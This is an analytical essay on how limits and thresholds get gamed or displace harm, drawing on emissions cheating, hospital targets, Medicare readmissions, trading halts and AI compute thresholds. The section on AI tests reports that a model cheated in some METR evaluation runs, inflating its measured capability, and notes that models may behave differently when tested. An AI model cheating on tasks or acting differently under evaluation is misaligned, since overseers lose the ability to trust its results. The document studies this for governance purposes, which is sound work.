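Much of the remaining disagreement is factual, and evidence from fields with older limits can help resolve it. One question is how much people game a limit when they can gain from it. Heim and Koessler expect little gaming of compute limits. Karnofsky expects a good deal of gaming when the consequences are harsh, and his critics expect more when the company itself judges whether it has crossed the limit.

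Another question is whether a limit reduces harm or just moves it elsewhere. A threshold on training compute might lead developers to improve their models in ways it doesn't cover, and a pause by one careful company might let a careless one take the lead. Estimates of expected harm could include these effects, but only if someone thinks to add them to the model.

The views also differ on how many false alarms are acceptable. Many are acceptable if a filter leads only to a closer look, but very few are if a threshold stops a company's work. Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause partly because it did not know whether an alarm would be correct.

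The last problem is delay, because measures closer to the harm tend to be available later. A developer knows its training compute before the model exists, but evidence of real harm may take years to arrive. A limit that depends on good evidence may therefore take effect only after the developer has replaced the model.

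## Are limits gamed, and how badly?

How hard people try to get under a limit depends on what a pass is worth to them and how much money or effort it takes to change the reading. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, can spend money or effort to alter his case before the Jury sees it. The Jury wants to judge the case as it was before the change, while the Contestant wants to pass without spending more than a pass is worth. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well and starts to admit pupils by the number of books at home. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

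### The arithmetic of getting under a limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator accepts any engine with a reading of 100 or less. A pass is worth 10 to the maker, and each point off the reading costs 2, without making the engine any cleaner. Lowering a reading from 103 to 100 costs 6, so the maker does it and comes out 4 ahead. Lowering it from 106 would cost 12, more than the pass is worth, so he doesn't. The break-even point is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 points above the limit, so engines with original readings up to 105 pass.

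A regulator who knows these numbers can correct for them by moving the limit to 95. Makers then find it worth paying for a fake improvement only if their engines start below 100, so the effective limit is 100, as the regulator intended. But engines between 95 and 100, which were always clean enough, now fail unless their makers pay. The maker of an engine at 99 has to spend 8 on a fake improvement to get the pass that an accurate reading would have earned under the old limit. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) evaluates rules by costs of this kind and finds that correcting for gaming raises the burden on the people subject to the rule.

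The correction also works for only one cost of faking a point. A maker who can fake a point for 1 can pass engines up to 105 even with the limit at 95. A maker who pays 4 per point can afford only 2.5 points, so his engines between 97.5 and 100 fail although they are clean. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* points out that a rule can become less fair this way, because some groups can game it more easily than others.

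Regulators rarely know how hard their rules are to game. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a rule-maker who has to learn this by publishing a rule, watching how people respond and adjusting it. Over many rounds, the average loss can approach that of the best fixed rule, even after accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. This could work for spam, where new cases arrive every second, but it is much less help with a limit meant to prevent a rare disaster, because the regulator can't risk many rounds of mistakes.

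Hardt and colleagues can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that each state has its own price, however a person got there. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), the best rule under this assumption is always a threshold, but the assumption is "strong and somewhat unrealistic". For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for finding a rule that is only locally optimal.

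These are worst-case results, and a rough correction can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested theirs on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much value a spammer would lose by making each change to a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, loses a lot because the link is the point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when these estimates were partly wrong and spammers did only a little gaming.

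### When the gap has no ceiling

In the engine example, nobody fakes more than five points, which limits the damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study cases where the gap between a measure and its goal can be very large. As in the earlier example of noisy readings, the measure is the goal plus a gap, M = G + ξ, but here high values are good. They keep only the cases where M is above a threshold, then raise the threshold.

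The result depends on how often very large gaps occur. If the gap follows a normal distribution, they are extremely rare. As the bar rises, the correlation between M and G among the cases that clear it falls towards zero, but so slowly that the measure stays useful even at high bars. If the gap follows a power law, large gaps are much more common, and cases that clear a very high bar usually do so because of a large gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. Among the top cases, the correlation is near zero under the weak law and negative under the strong one.

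The correlation can turn negative even when the gap is unrelated to the goal, because with a power law, the larger the gap a case needs, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the bar is at 10, and the frequency of large gaps falls with the fifth power of their size. A case with a goal of 1 needs a gap of at least 9 and scores 13 on average if it passes. A case with a goal of 0 needs a gap of at least 10 and scores 13.3 on average if it passes. So among the cases that pass, those with lower goal values tend to score higher. As the bar rises in this model, the average goal among passing cases improves at first, then drops back to what it would have been with no selection.

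El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning about selecting cases by a measure when the gap between the measure and the goal has heavy tails. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, keeping much less than the top half of cases can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the figure is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which many people would consider good, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call such a simple example suggestive but not compelling.

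Most of these results assume that the gap is independent of the goal. That is doubtful for a safety limit, since the maker of a very dirty engine needs a larger false reading than the maker of a nearly clean one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal itself. The effect is *benign* if the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum. When the goal and gap are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the gap, the effect is benign whether or not the two are related.

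Their heavy-tailed example is worse. They build it so that large gaps occur mostly where the goal is poor, so raising the bar drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. A thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. If the frequency of large gaps drops with the cube of their size, doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. If it drops with the fourth power, doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to about an eighth. This one constructed case shows that a thin tail doesn't always protect the goal, because it also matters which cases have the large gaps.

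Some of this applies to limits as well as targets, because a limit selects every case that clears a threshold. The effect depends on how many cases the limit excludes. If 95% of engines can meet it, selection is weak, and even a badly behaved gap between the proxy and the real goal does little damage. If only 1% can, selection is as strong as in a contest for the top 1%. Unlike a target, a limit gives no reason to keep pushing the measure once it is met.

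Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that neither paper includes anyone who creates the gap on purpose. Gaming can produce large gaps that honest measurement error would almost never produce, and their size depends on whether hiding more costs more money. If each point costs money, the gap stops growing when the money runs out, but some tricks cost the same however much they hide.

### Volkswagen and the monitored days

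The software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests cost about the same however much pollution it hid, and once engineers had written it, the company could copy it into every car. It used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect when a car was on a test stand, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

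The evidence that exposed it came from a different instrument. Engineers at West Virginia University had fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made it hard to argue that the analysers simply read too high or that no diesel could meet the limit on the road. A safety margin would not have helped, because if the regulator had lowered the limit by a tenth to allow for gaming, the same software could have passed the stricter test.

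The economist Eric Zou found a much smaller effect in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for airborne particles sample the air only every sixth day, on dates the government publishes in advance. Zou used daily satellite data to compare the air over these monitors on sampling days and on the days between. Particle levels were about 1.6% lower on sampling days. The difference was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was most likely to break the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests local governments helped lower the levels.

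The monitors accurately recorded cleaner air on those days, but the days were not a fair sample of the year. If the reduction happened only on sampling days, the recorded average fell by 1.6% while the air people breathed improved by only a sixth of that, or less than 0.3%. A gap this small would not affect whether most cities met the standard. It matters for cities close to the limit, which are also the ones with a reason to create the gap.

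### England's four-hour limit

Emergency departments in England have to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of their patients within four hours of arrival. This government target works as a limit for each patient, because a visit of 239 minutes counts the same as one of 60. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% mark in any week was fined about $300 for every patient who had stayed over four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

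Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the wider system of health targets in England up to 2004 and compared it with Soviet planning. They define gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point", and include neglect of unmeasured work. For example, when family doctors were told to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies refused to book appointments further ahead than that, even for patients who wanted a later one.

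They argue that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, the government can't tell which of four things has happened. The hospital may be doing well in every respect. It may have met the target by letting other work get worse, or by actions that defeat the target's purpose. Or it may have missed the target and altered the data. They also expect gaming to spread, because honest managers see others rewarded for it and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

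Bevan and Hood's work gives reason to suspect gaming when many patients leave a hospital just before the four-hour limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found a very large spike in departures just before the limit in the records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The evidence from the same patients' death records was more favourable.

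The limit applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so Gruber and colleagues estimated what waits would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from the four-hour mark, below 180 minutes and above 400, and used it to estimate the waits in between. Comparing this curve with the real waits, they estimate that the limit saved affected patients 21 minutes on average, or 8%. Patients whom it moved from over four hours to under four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

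Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra admissions involved so little treatment that many seem to have been made just to meet the time limit. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients affected by the limit, and the reduction a year after the visit was 3%.

Falsified times do not explain the spike. The last digits of honestly recorded waits should be evenly spread, and Gruber and colleagues judged from the digits that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. Many hospitals also missed the 95% mark by less than two percentage points and were penalised for it, which would be strange if records were easy to change.

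The estimate of lives saved depends on stronger assumptions, including that the limit had no effect on patients who would have left within three hours anyway, and that the patients whom doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited as long. Gruber and colleagues tested the second assumption by looking for unexplained jumps at the four-hour mark in characteristics doctors can't change, such as age, and found little. Doctors could still have picked patients by some sign of illness missing from the records. The estimate also covers only the effect of the incentive, with staff and computer systems held fixed, so it leaves out whatever hospitals gained or lost by reorganising around the limit.

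The reason fewer patients died is less certain. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in the groups whose admissions rose most, which suggests that shorter waits were the reason. In a column for VoxEU, the three economists say that this comparison is not causal, though they consider the evidence strong. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a later English study that also links longer waits to more deaths, although this may simply be because sicker patients wait longer. Results from Australia are less clear. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 hospitals found less overcrowding after a four-hour rule came in, but could not determine whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

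The English findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood, who wrote about an earlier period and mainly argued that no one can tell from reported waits alone what a hospital has done. Gruber and colleagues could say more because they had death records, which emergency staff couldn't adjust. They found both distorted decisions and a large benefit, so the gaming doesn't show that the limit failed.

### What a spike at the threshold can show

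Bunching is therefore good evidence that people respond to a limit, but poor evidence of how they respond. In the engine example, when the limit is 100, makers of dirty engines pay to lower their readings and a spike appears at 100. When the limit is 95, the same kind of spike appears at 95, even though every engine that passes is now clean enough. Makers who honestly cleaned up their engines just enough to pass would also produce a spike.

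Some of a spike can also come from people who were well within the limit and moved closer to it. Bevan and Hood warn that a target gives anyone doing better than it a reason to slip back to the standard. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of rules that cap the hours airline crews may work. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the cap as they can, so the average crew may be more overworked than before anyone counted the hours, even though the cap stops the longest shifts and nobody has falsified a reading.

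To separate these explanations, an investigator needs a second measurement that the people subject to the limit don't control. The engineers in West Virginia used road tests, Zou used satellite data, and Gruber and colleagues used death records.

### Cheating and pressure in tests of AI models

Tests of AI models often lack such a second measurement, and the first can be hard to interpret. The independent evaluator METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

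If a regulator had set a capability threshold at, say, 40 hours, the model would have been far below it if runs with cheating counted as failures and far above it if they counted as successes. Neither method is obviously right. Counting these runs as successes may overstate the model's ability, because cheating doesn't show that it could do the task. Counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have done the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. The cheating may also be a concern in itself, which a time horizon was never meant to measure.

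The error is also in an unusual direction, because cheating made the model look more capable, and so more likely to trigger a limit, whereas the engine maker cheats to look safer. A developer who wanted to avoid the limit would have good reason to argue for the stricter scoring, and might well be right. Models may also behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

Karnofsky's view that the threat of a ruinous pause puts pressure on a company's own assessors comes from experience. While Anthropic's old policy was in force, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

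Karnofsky's account is useful because it comes from inside the process, but it is evidence of a motive, not of a false result. It also supports his own case for removing the commitment that caused the pressure. Still, it fits the company's incentives, since a pass was worth a great deal and leaning towards the convenient reading of mixed evidence had almost no downside, at least until someone checked.

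His solution was to make the consequences less severe. In the engine example, cutting the value of a pass from 10 to 2 would reduce the gaming from five points to one. But lowering the value of a pass means lowering the penalty for failure, so makers would also have less reason to clean up their engines. The change is worthwhile only if the reduction in gaming outweighs that weaker incentive.

### Remedies and what they cost

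A margin, such as lowering the limit from 100 to 95, suits cases where each point of gaming costs money and the regulator knows roughly how much. It holds honest people to a stricter limit because others cheat, and it fails against any trick that costs the same at every limit. In practice, regulators usually have to guess how large the margin should be.

Unannounced checks deal with more kinds of gaming. Suppose the limit is back at 100, and the regulator gives one engine in ten a surprise road test and fines the maker 50 for a false reading. This adds 5 to the expected cost of faking. For an engine at 103, faking now costs 11, more than the 10 a pass is worth. If actually removing a point of pollution costs 3, the maker can clean up the engine for 9 and come out 1 ahead. With these numbers, any maker that can profit from a pass does better by cleaning up than by cheating. Checks can also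 deter a trick with a fixed cost, if they can detect it and the fine is large enough.

Checking at random times is better than keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues call secret rules fragile, because the details may leak and outsiders can often work them out by watching who passes. Manheim agrees that secrecy becomes less effective with use, and adds that people who don't know what a measure rewards may stop trying to meet it. Choosing dates at random avoids most of these problems. If the American monitors had sampled on unpredictable days, cities would have had to keep the air clean all the time to get the same benefit, and the rule itself could have stayed public. Random checks can still be unfair, since a firm that has only one bad day may happen to be checked that day.

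Manheim also considers choosing part of the measure after everyone has acted, for instance by dropping an indicator that people have plainly gamed. This is hard to prepare for, but it gives whoever chooses a lot of power, and people may suspect them of favouring someone. Manheim suggests that someone not directly involved should make the choice, using a procedure known beforehand.

Using several indicators helps if they are hard to fool at the same time. If an engine must pass two tests and each costs 2 a point to fake, a maker who could fake 5 points on one test can fake only 2.5 on both with the same budget. If one piece of software can fool both, the second test adds nothing. Manheim makes a similar point about schools, where testing more subjects is no defence against pupils who cheat in exams. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies to weaken Goodhart effects, but they present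 this as a direction for research, not a result. England's health system already had about 50 kinds of targets, and Bevan and Hood cite economic theory in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. Adding a road test to the official engine test would have helped more than adding another test on the same stand, because the road test would have failed in different ways.

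Using an outside assessor addresses the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because the assessor doesn't lose a product launch if it finds that a model has crossed a line. But the assessor also needs to be independent of whoever set the limit, since a government that has promised shorter hospital waits wants good figures as much as the hospitals do. Bevan and Hood note that the bodies overseeing English targets had only limited independence. Manheim warns that officials may leak a secret measure if their superiors judge them on the results.

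An independent assessor can also be misled if the measured party controls what the assessor sees. An honest technician at an official laboratory would still have passed a Volkswagen, because the car behaved differently on the test stand. An outside evaluator of an AI model would face the same problem if it could test only through an interface the developer had prepared, on dates the developer knew. The evaluator would need to choose the tests and their timing, and to read the records of individual runs. Without such records, METR could not have given two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

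### How much of the benefit survives

To judge how much of a limit's benefit gaming cancels, researchers need to know how much of the improvement in the reading also appears in an independent measure of harm. Very little did for Volkswagen's cars, and about a sixth did for the American monitors, if cities cut pollution only on sampling days. For the English hospitals, the share can't be calculated because minutes and deaths are different units, but there was clearly some benefit. Researchers also need to compare the limit with a weaker one or none, because a limit that loses half its improvement to gaming may still reduce harm more than a rule that nobody games but that achieves less.

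The most convincing evidence would come from randomly varying the opportunity to game. A regulator could announce some inspections and not others, then compare the readings. The difference would estimate how much preparation changed the announced readings, as long as the two groups were otherwise alike.

For training compute, bunching would show up as an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ operations. It would be hard to recognise because few developers train models that large, and some may have stopped there because of cost. Gaming is easier to test for with capability thresholds. An outside team could repeat a developer's evaluations on a range of models, some far below the threshold and some close to it. If the developer's tests are just weak, its results should fall short of the outside team's by a similar amount across the range. A shortfall mainly near the threshold would more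 likely be due to pressure to stay below it.

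## Does a limit reduce harm or move it?

A limit can move harm even when everyone subject to it is honest. The people who have to meet it usually manage several hazards with a fixed amount of money, time and attention. If the limit covers only one hazard, meeting it may take resources away from managing the others. The readings stay accurate, so checks for gaming won't detect the problem.

### Ten units of effort

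Suppose a plant manager has ten units of effort to divide between two hazards, fires and chemical leaks. Each causes harm of 100/(1 + effort), so each unit of effort spent on a hazard reduces its harm by less than the one before. The regulator measures only fires.

| Rule | Effort on fires | Effort on leaks | Harm from fires | Harm from leaks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
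| Limit of 10 on fires | 9 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Minimise fires | 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 100 | 109.1 |

The limit removes 6.7 units of harm from fires and adds 33.3 from leaks, or five units added for each one removed. Most of the added harm comes from the last few units of effort moved from leaks to fires. Moving the ninth unit lowers the harm from fires from 11.1 to 10 but raises the harm from leaks from 33.3 to 50. A looser limit of 15 would add little harm, since the manager could meet it with 5.7 units of effort on fires, and total harm would rise only from 33.3 to 33.8.

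The result also depends on how the manager divided her effort before the limit. If she had been spending one unit on fires and nine on leaks, total harm would have been 60, and a limit of 20 on fires would have cut it to 34.3. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same point about a factory whose managers judge it by the number of nails it produces. If the factory has been making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould gives more nails and better ones. Pushing for more nails has to harm something else only when the factory can no longer increase production without making anything else worse.

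A limit can also increase total effort. If the plant's owner pays for four extra units so that the manager can meet the limit of 10 and still keep five units on leaks, total harm falls to 26.7. Splitting the 14 units equally would reduce harm slightly more, to 25, but without the limit the owner might never have paid for the extra four.

### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could reward results. In their model, the employer can't see a worker's effort, only noisy signals of it, and pays a wage that rises linearly with those signals. The worker dislikes risk. In the version relevant here, how burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total effort, so giving more attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome. He will also do a certain amount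 of work without any bonus.

One of their examples is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. He then has no reason to favour speed or care and will divide his time as the owner asks.

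This result is extreme because the builder can swap one kind of effort for the other without loss. The bonus also keeps growing with the measured result, which makes speed a target. If he only had to finish by a fixed date, he could stop hurrying once he was sure of meeting it, much as the plant manager had one unit left for leaks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat tasks that affect each other's cost. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward for it is proportional to

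B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes it harder to add effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The reward should be smaller if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative), because the reward then helps both. For example, a workshop that sweeps more often to meet a dust limit also has less dust to catch fire.

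*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine. A person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each, but can describe only some of them to the machine. Resources are limited, so the attributes eventually compete. The machine then increases the described attributes as far as it can. If this process converges, every attribute the person left out ends at its lowest possible value. The last row of the table is an example, where no effort goes to leaks.

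The same paper also includes a theorem on when such a machine must eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. The conditions are roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The plant differs in two ways: harm from leaks can't exceed 100, and the manager stops once she meets the limit, while the machine never stops. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about targets.

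Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the person left out of the description. In the plant, this would mean keeping five units on leaks, and the manager would have to tell the regulator that she can't meet the limit of 10 without more resources. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. The other is for the person to update the description regularly so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If it might waste resources, the safest course in their model is to switch it off at once.

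### Hospital readmissions

The best-measured case comes from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Since October 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The government announced the penalties in 2010, and they at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions over three years with the number expected for its patients, and hospitals that exceed that number can lose up to 3% of their payments. Because hospitals are compared with the national average, about half will face a penalty however much they improve, according to *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017).

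Readmissions fell, but Medicare does not count every patient who returns to the hospital. Hospitals can keep a patient "under observation", often on the same wards and with the same staff as inpatients, and bill the stay as outpatient care. Medicare counts an observation stay as neither a first admission nor a readmission.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated readmission rates from 8.9 million hospital stays. On Medicare's definition, readmissions for the three conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, from 22.14% to 20.65%. They fell by only 0.66 points when the researchers counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns. On Medicare's definition, the three conditions also improved by 0.35 points more than conditions outside the programme. With observation stays counted, they improved by 0.10 points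 less, a difference that could be due to chance.

Readmissions also fell more at hospitals exempt from the penalties than at hospitals subject to them, whichever definition the researchers used. Many of the exempt hospitals are unusual, such as federal hospitals and those in Maryland, which weakens the comparison. Still, it does not support the idea that the penalties caused the fall.

Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found little sign that hospitals avoided penalties by moving patients out of the readmission count and into observation stays. Between the period before the programme and the first two years of penalties, observation stays rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of all stays for the three conditions covered by the programme, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for similar conditions outside it. Once the penalties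 began, the share grew faster for the three covered conditions by 0.02 percentage points a month, or about half a point over two years.

Medicare's payment audits may be another cause. Wright and colleagues think hospitals had more to gain by avoiding the auditors, who were challenging payments for short inpatient stays, than by avoiding readmission penalties. The auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, about seven times the readmission penalties for 2022. The average penalty in 2018 was $217,000 for a whole hospital, while treating a stay as observation can cut the payment for that stay by more than 75%.

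Albritton and colleagues looked for avoidance at the 30-day cutoff. A hospital that used observation to escape the penalty would have a reason to keep a returning patient under observation longer on day 30 than on day 31. They found no such difference across 19,815 observation stays of heart failure patients. At hospitals that had not received a penalty, stays were about an hour longer just before the cutoff, but this difference was not significant in other statistical models.

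Much of the improvement in the official figure came from patients leaving the count, mostly for reasons unrelated to the penalties, so it would be wrong to call this gaming or to blame the limit for it. But a regulator who watched only the official figure would have credited the programme with a success it probably didn't have.

### Whether more patients died

Reducing readmissions would do more harm than good if hospitals did it by turning away patients who needed to come back. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2018 that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose after the programme's announcement for heart failure and pneumonia, though not for heart attack. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning patients away. In JAMA Cardiology the same year, Gupta and colleagues reported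 on heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, reached the opposite conclusion from about nine million hospital stays between 2006 and 2014. Deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before the government announced the programme, and the researchers trace the start of the heart failure rise to 2007. If the programme had caused deaths, the rise should have steepened at the announcement or when the penalties began, but they found no significant change at either date.

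Their result weakens the case that the penalties killed people, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. After the announcement, the monthly rise in the heart failure death rate grew by 0.006 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). An increase at the top of that interval would add up to 0.45 points over the 30 months before the penalties began. If the whole 0.35-point advantage in official readmissions had been real, a 0.05-point increase in deaths would have meant one extra death for every seven readmissions avoided.

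The same study shows a less noticed change in deaths in hospital. Before the announcement, they were falling by 0.021 points a month for heart attack and 0.014 for heart failure. Both declines nearly stopped between the announcement and the penalties, then resumed at their old speed. Hospitals might have diverted attention from inpatients to discharge planning, as the effort models would predict, but chance or a change in the mix of patients seems at least as likely. It is hard to see why hospitals would stop diverting attention just as the penalties took effect, and pneumonia deaths in hospital kept falling throughout.

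There is therefore no good evidence that the programme reduced total harm, and the studies disagree on whether it increased it.

### Trading halts

A limit can also move harm to a different time. Exchanges halt trading after a large fall to give investors a chance to think and check their information. But investors know the threshold, and a halt will stop them from selling just when they may most want to.

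In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market of rational investors who disagree about how fast companies' earnings will grow. The optimists borrow to hold more shares. They can't reduce their holdings during a halt, however bad the news gets, so they don't want to enter one with large debts. As the price nears the threshold, they sell, which leaves the more pessimistic investors to set the price. This pushes the price down further, makes it more volatile and makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

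The basic version of the model leaves out panic and mistaken orders, the problems a halt is meant to solve, so it describes a harm from halts but does not measure whether the benefits outweigh it.

China's stock market in January 2016 fits the model well. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The rule first applied on January 4, and the index hit both thresholds that afternoon. On January 7 the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

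This doesn't prove that the rule caused the falls, because Chinese shares had been volatile for months and investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency. The speed of the second fall on each day is stronger evidence, because after the pause the market was only two percentage points from the threshold that would close it. American exchanges leave more room between thresholds, which are set at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the American market fell by 7% on four days but never by 13%.

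Selling can also move to another market. If an exchange halts trading in shares while futures on them still trade elsewhere, investors who want to sell can sell the futures instead. Prices on the halted exchange would not fall during a fifteen-minute halt, but the selling would have moved to a market with fewer buyers. Chinese companies' shares and futures also trade in Hong Kong and Singapore, where the mainland rule did not apply. A fair test of a halt would therefore follow prices in all the connected markets for several days, including the hours before the halt.

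### AI ability that a count of training misses

Supporters of training-compute thresholds want them mainly as a first filter, but the filter works only if dangerous models can't avoid it. Developers can make a model more capable in several ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

A developer can make a model more capable without increasing its training compute by using more computing at inference, when the model answers. The developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in ten tries, and a program can check its answers. In 20 tries, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

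Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The large model may be well above the threshold, but the small one takes much less compute to train and can still learn some of the same skills. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, also takes a fraction of the original compute. In both cases, the developer may be a different company from the one that trained the original model and have no access to its records.

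None of the training-compute thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attaches any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that once needed 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer makes up the difference with inference. The figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold saving would take a model from the American threshold of 10²⁶ down to the European one of 10²⁵.

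The European threshold formally counts refinement, but this is hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves. No jurisdiction in that survey has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

Smaller models are improving. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed test scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would exaggerate the trend. A smaller model also doesn't always take less compute to train. A model a tenth as large takes about the same compute if it learns from ten times as much text. The finding therefore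 shows that capable models now run on cheaper machines, but not how much their training compute has fallen.

Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns and found that they needed less computing than ordinary work such as predicting protein structures. Lowering the compute threshold enough to stop these campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

It is also unclear whether the thresholds cause any of this. Developers use inference and distillation because they make models better or cheaper, and would do so without the law. As with observation stays, the count can cover less even when nobody is trying to avoid it. If the thresholds were pushing developers towards methods that are harder to monitor, regulators would have to weigh that harm against the thresholds' benefits. If the shift would have happened anyway, the thresholds do no extra harm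 but cover less and less. Either way, regulators need some other measure for what happens after training. Ansari rates 20 possible controls on inference and finds commercial technology already in use for 15 of them, but this assessment assumes that the company cooperates. Such controls also become much less effective once people can run a model on their own computers.

### Security at Anthropic

A limit can shift effort within a single company. Karnofsky recalls that much of the work to meet the security requirement in Anthropic's earlier safety policy went into a handful of measures, especially controls on how much data can leave the company's network. A model's parameters fill very large files, so stealing them takes a long time if data can be copied out only slowly.

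Karnofsky considers these controls a fairly good bet, but he worries that they drew effort away from duller security work, the many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He also doubts that protecting the parameters was the most important aim, though he had argued for it himself. Staff disagreed about whether the requirement included protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the parameters.

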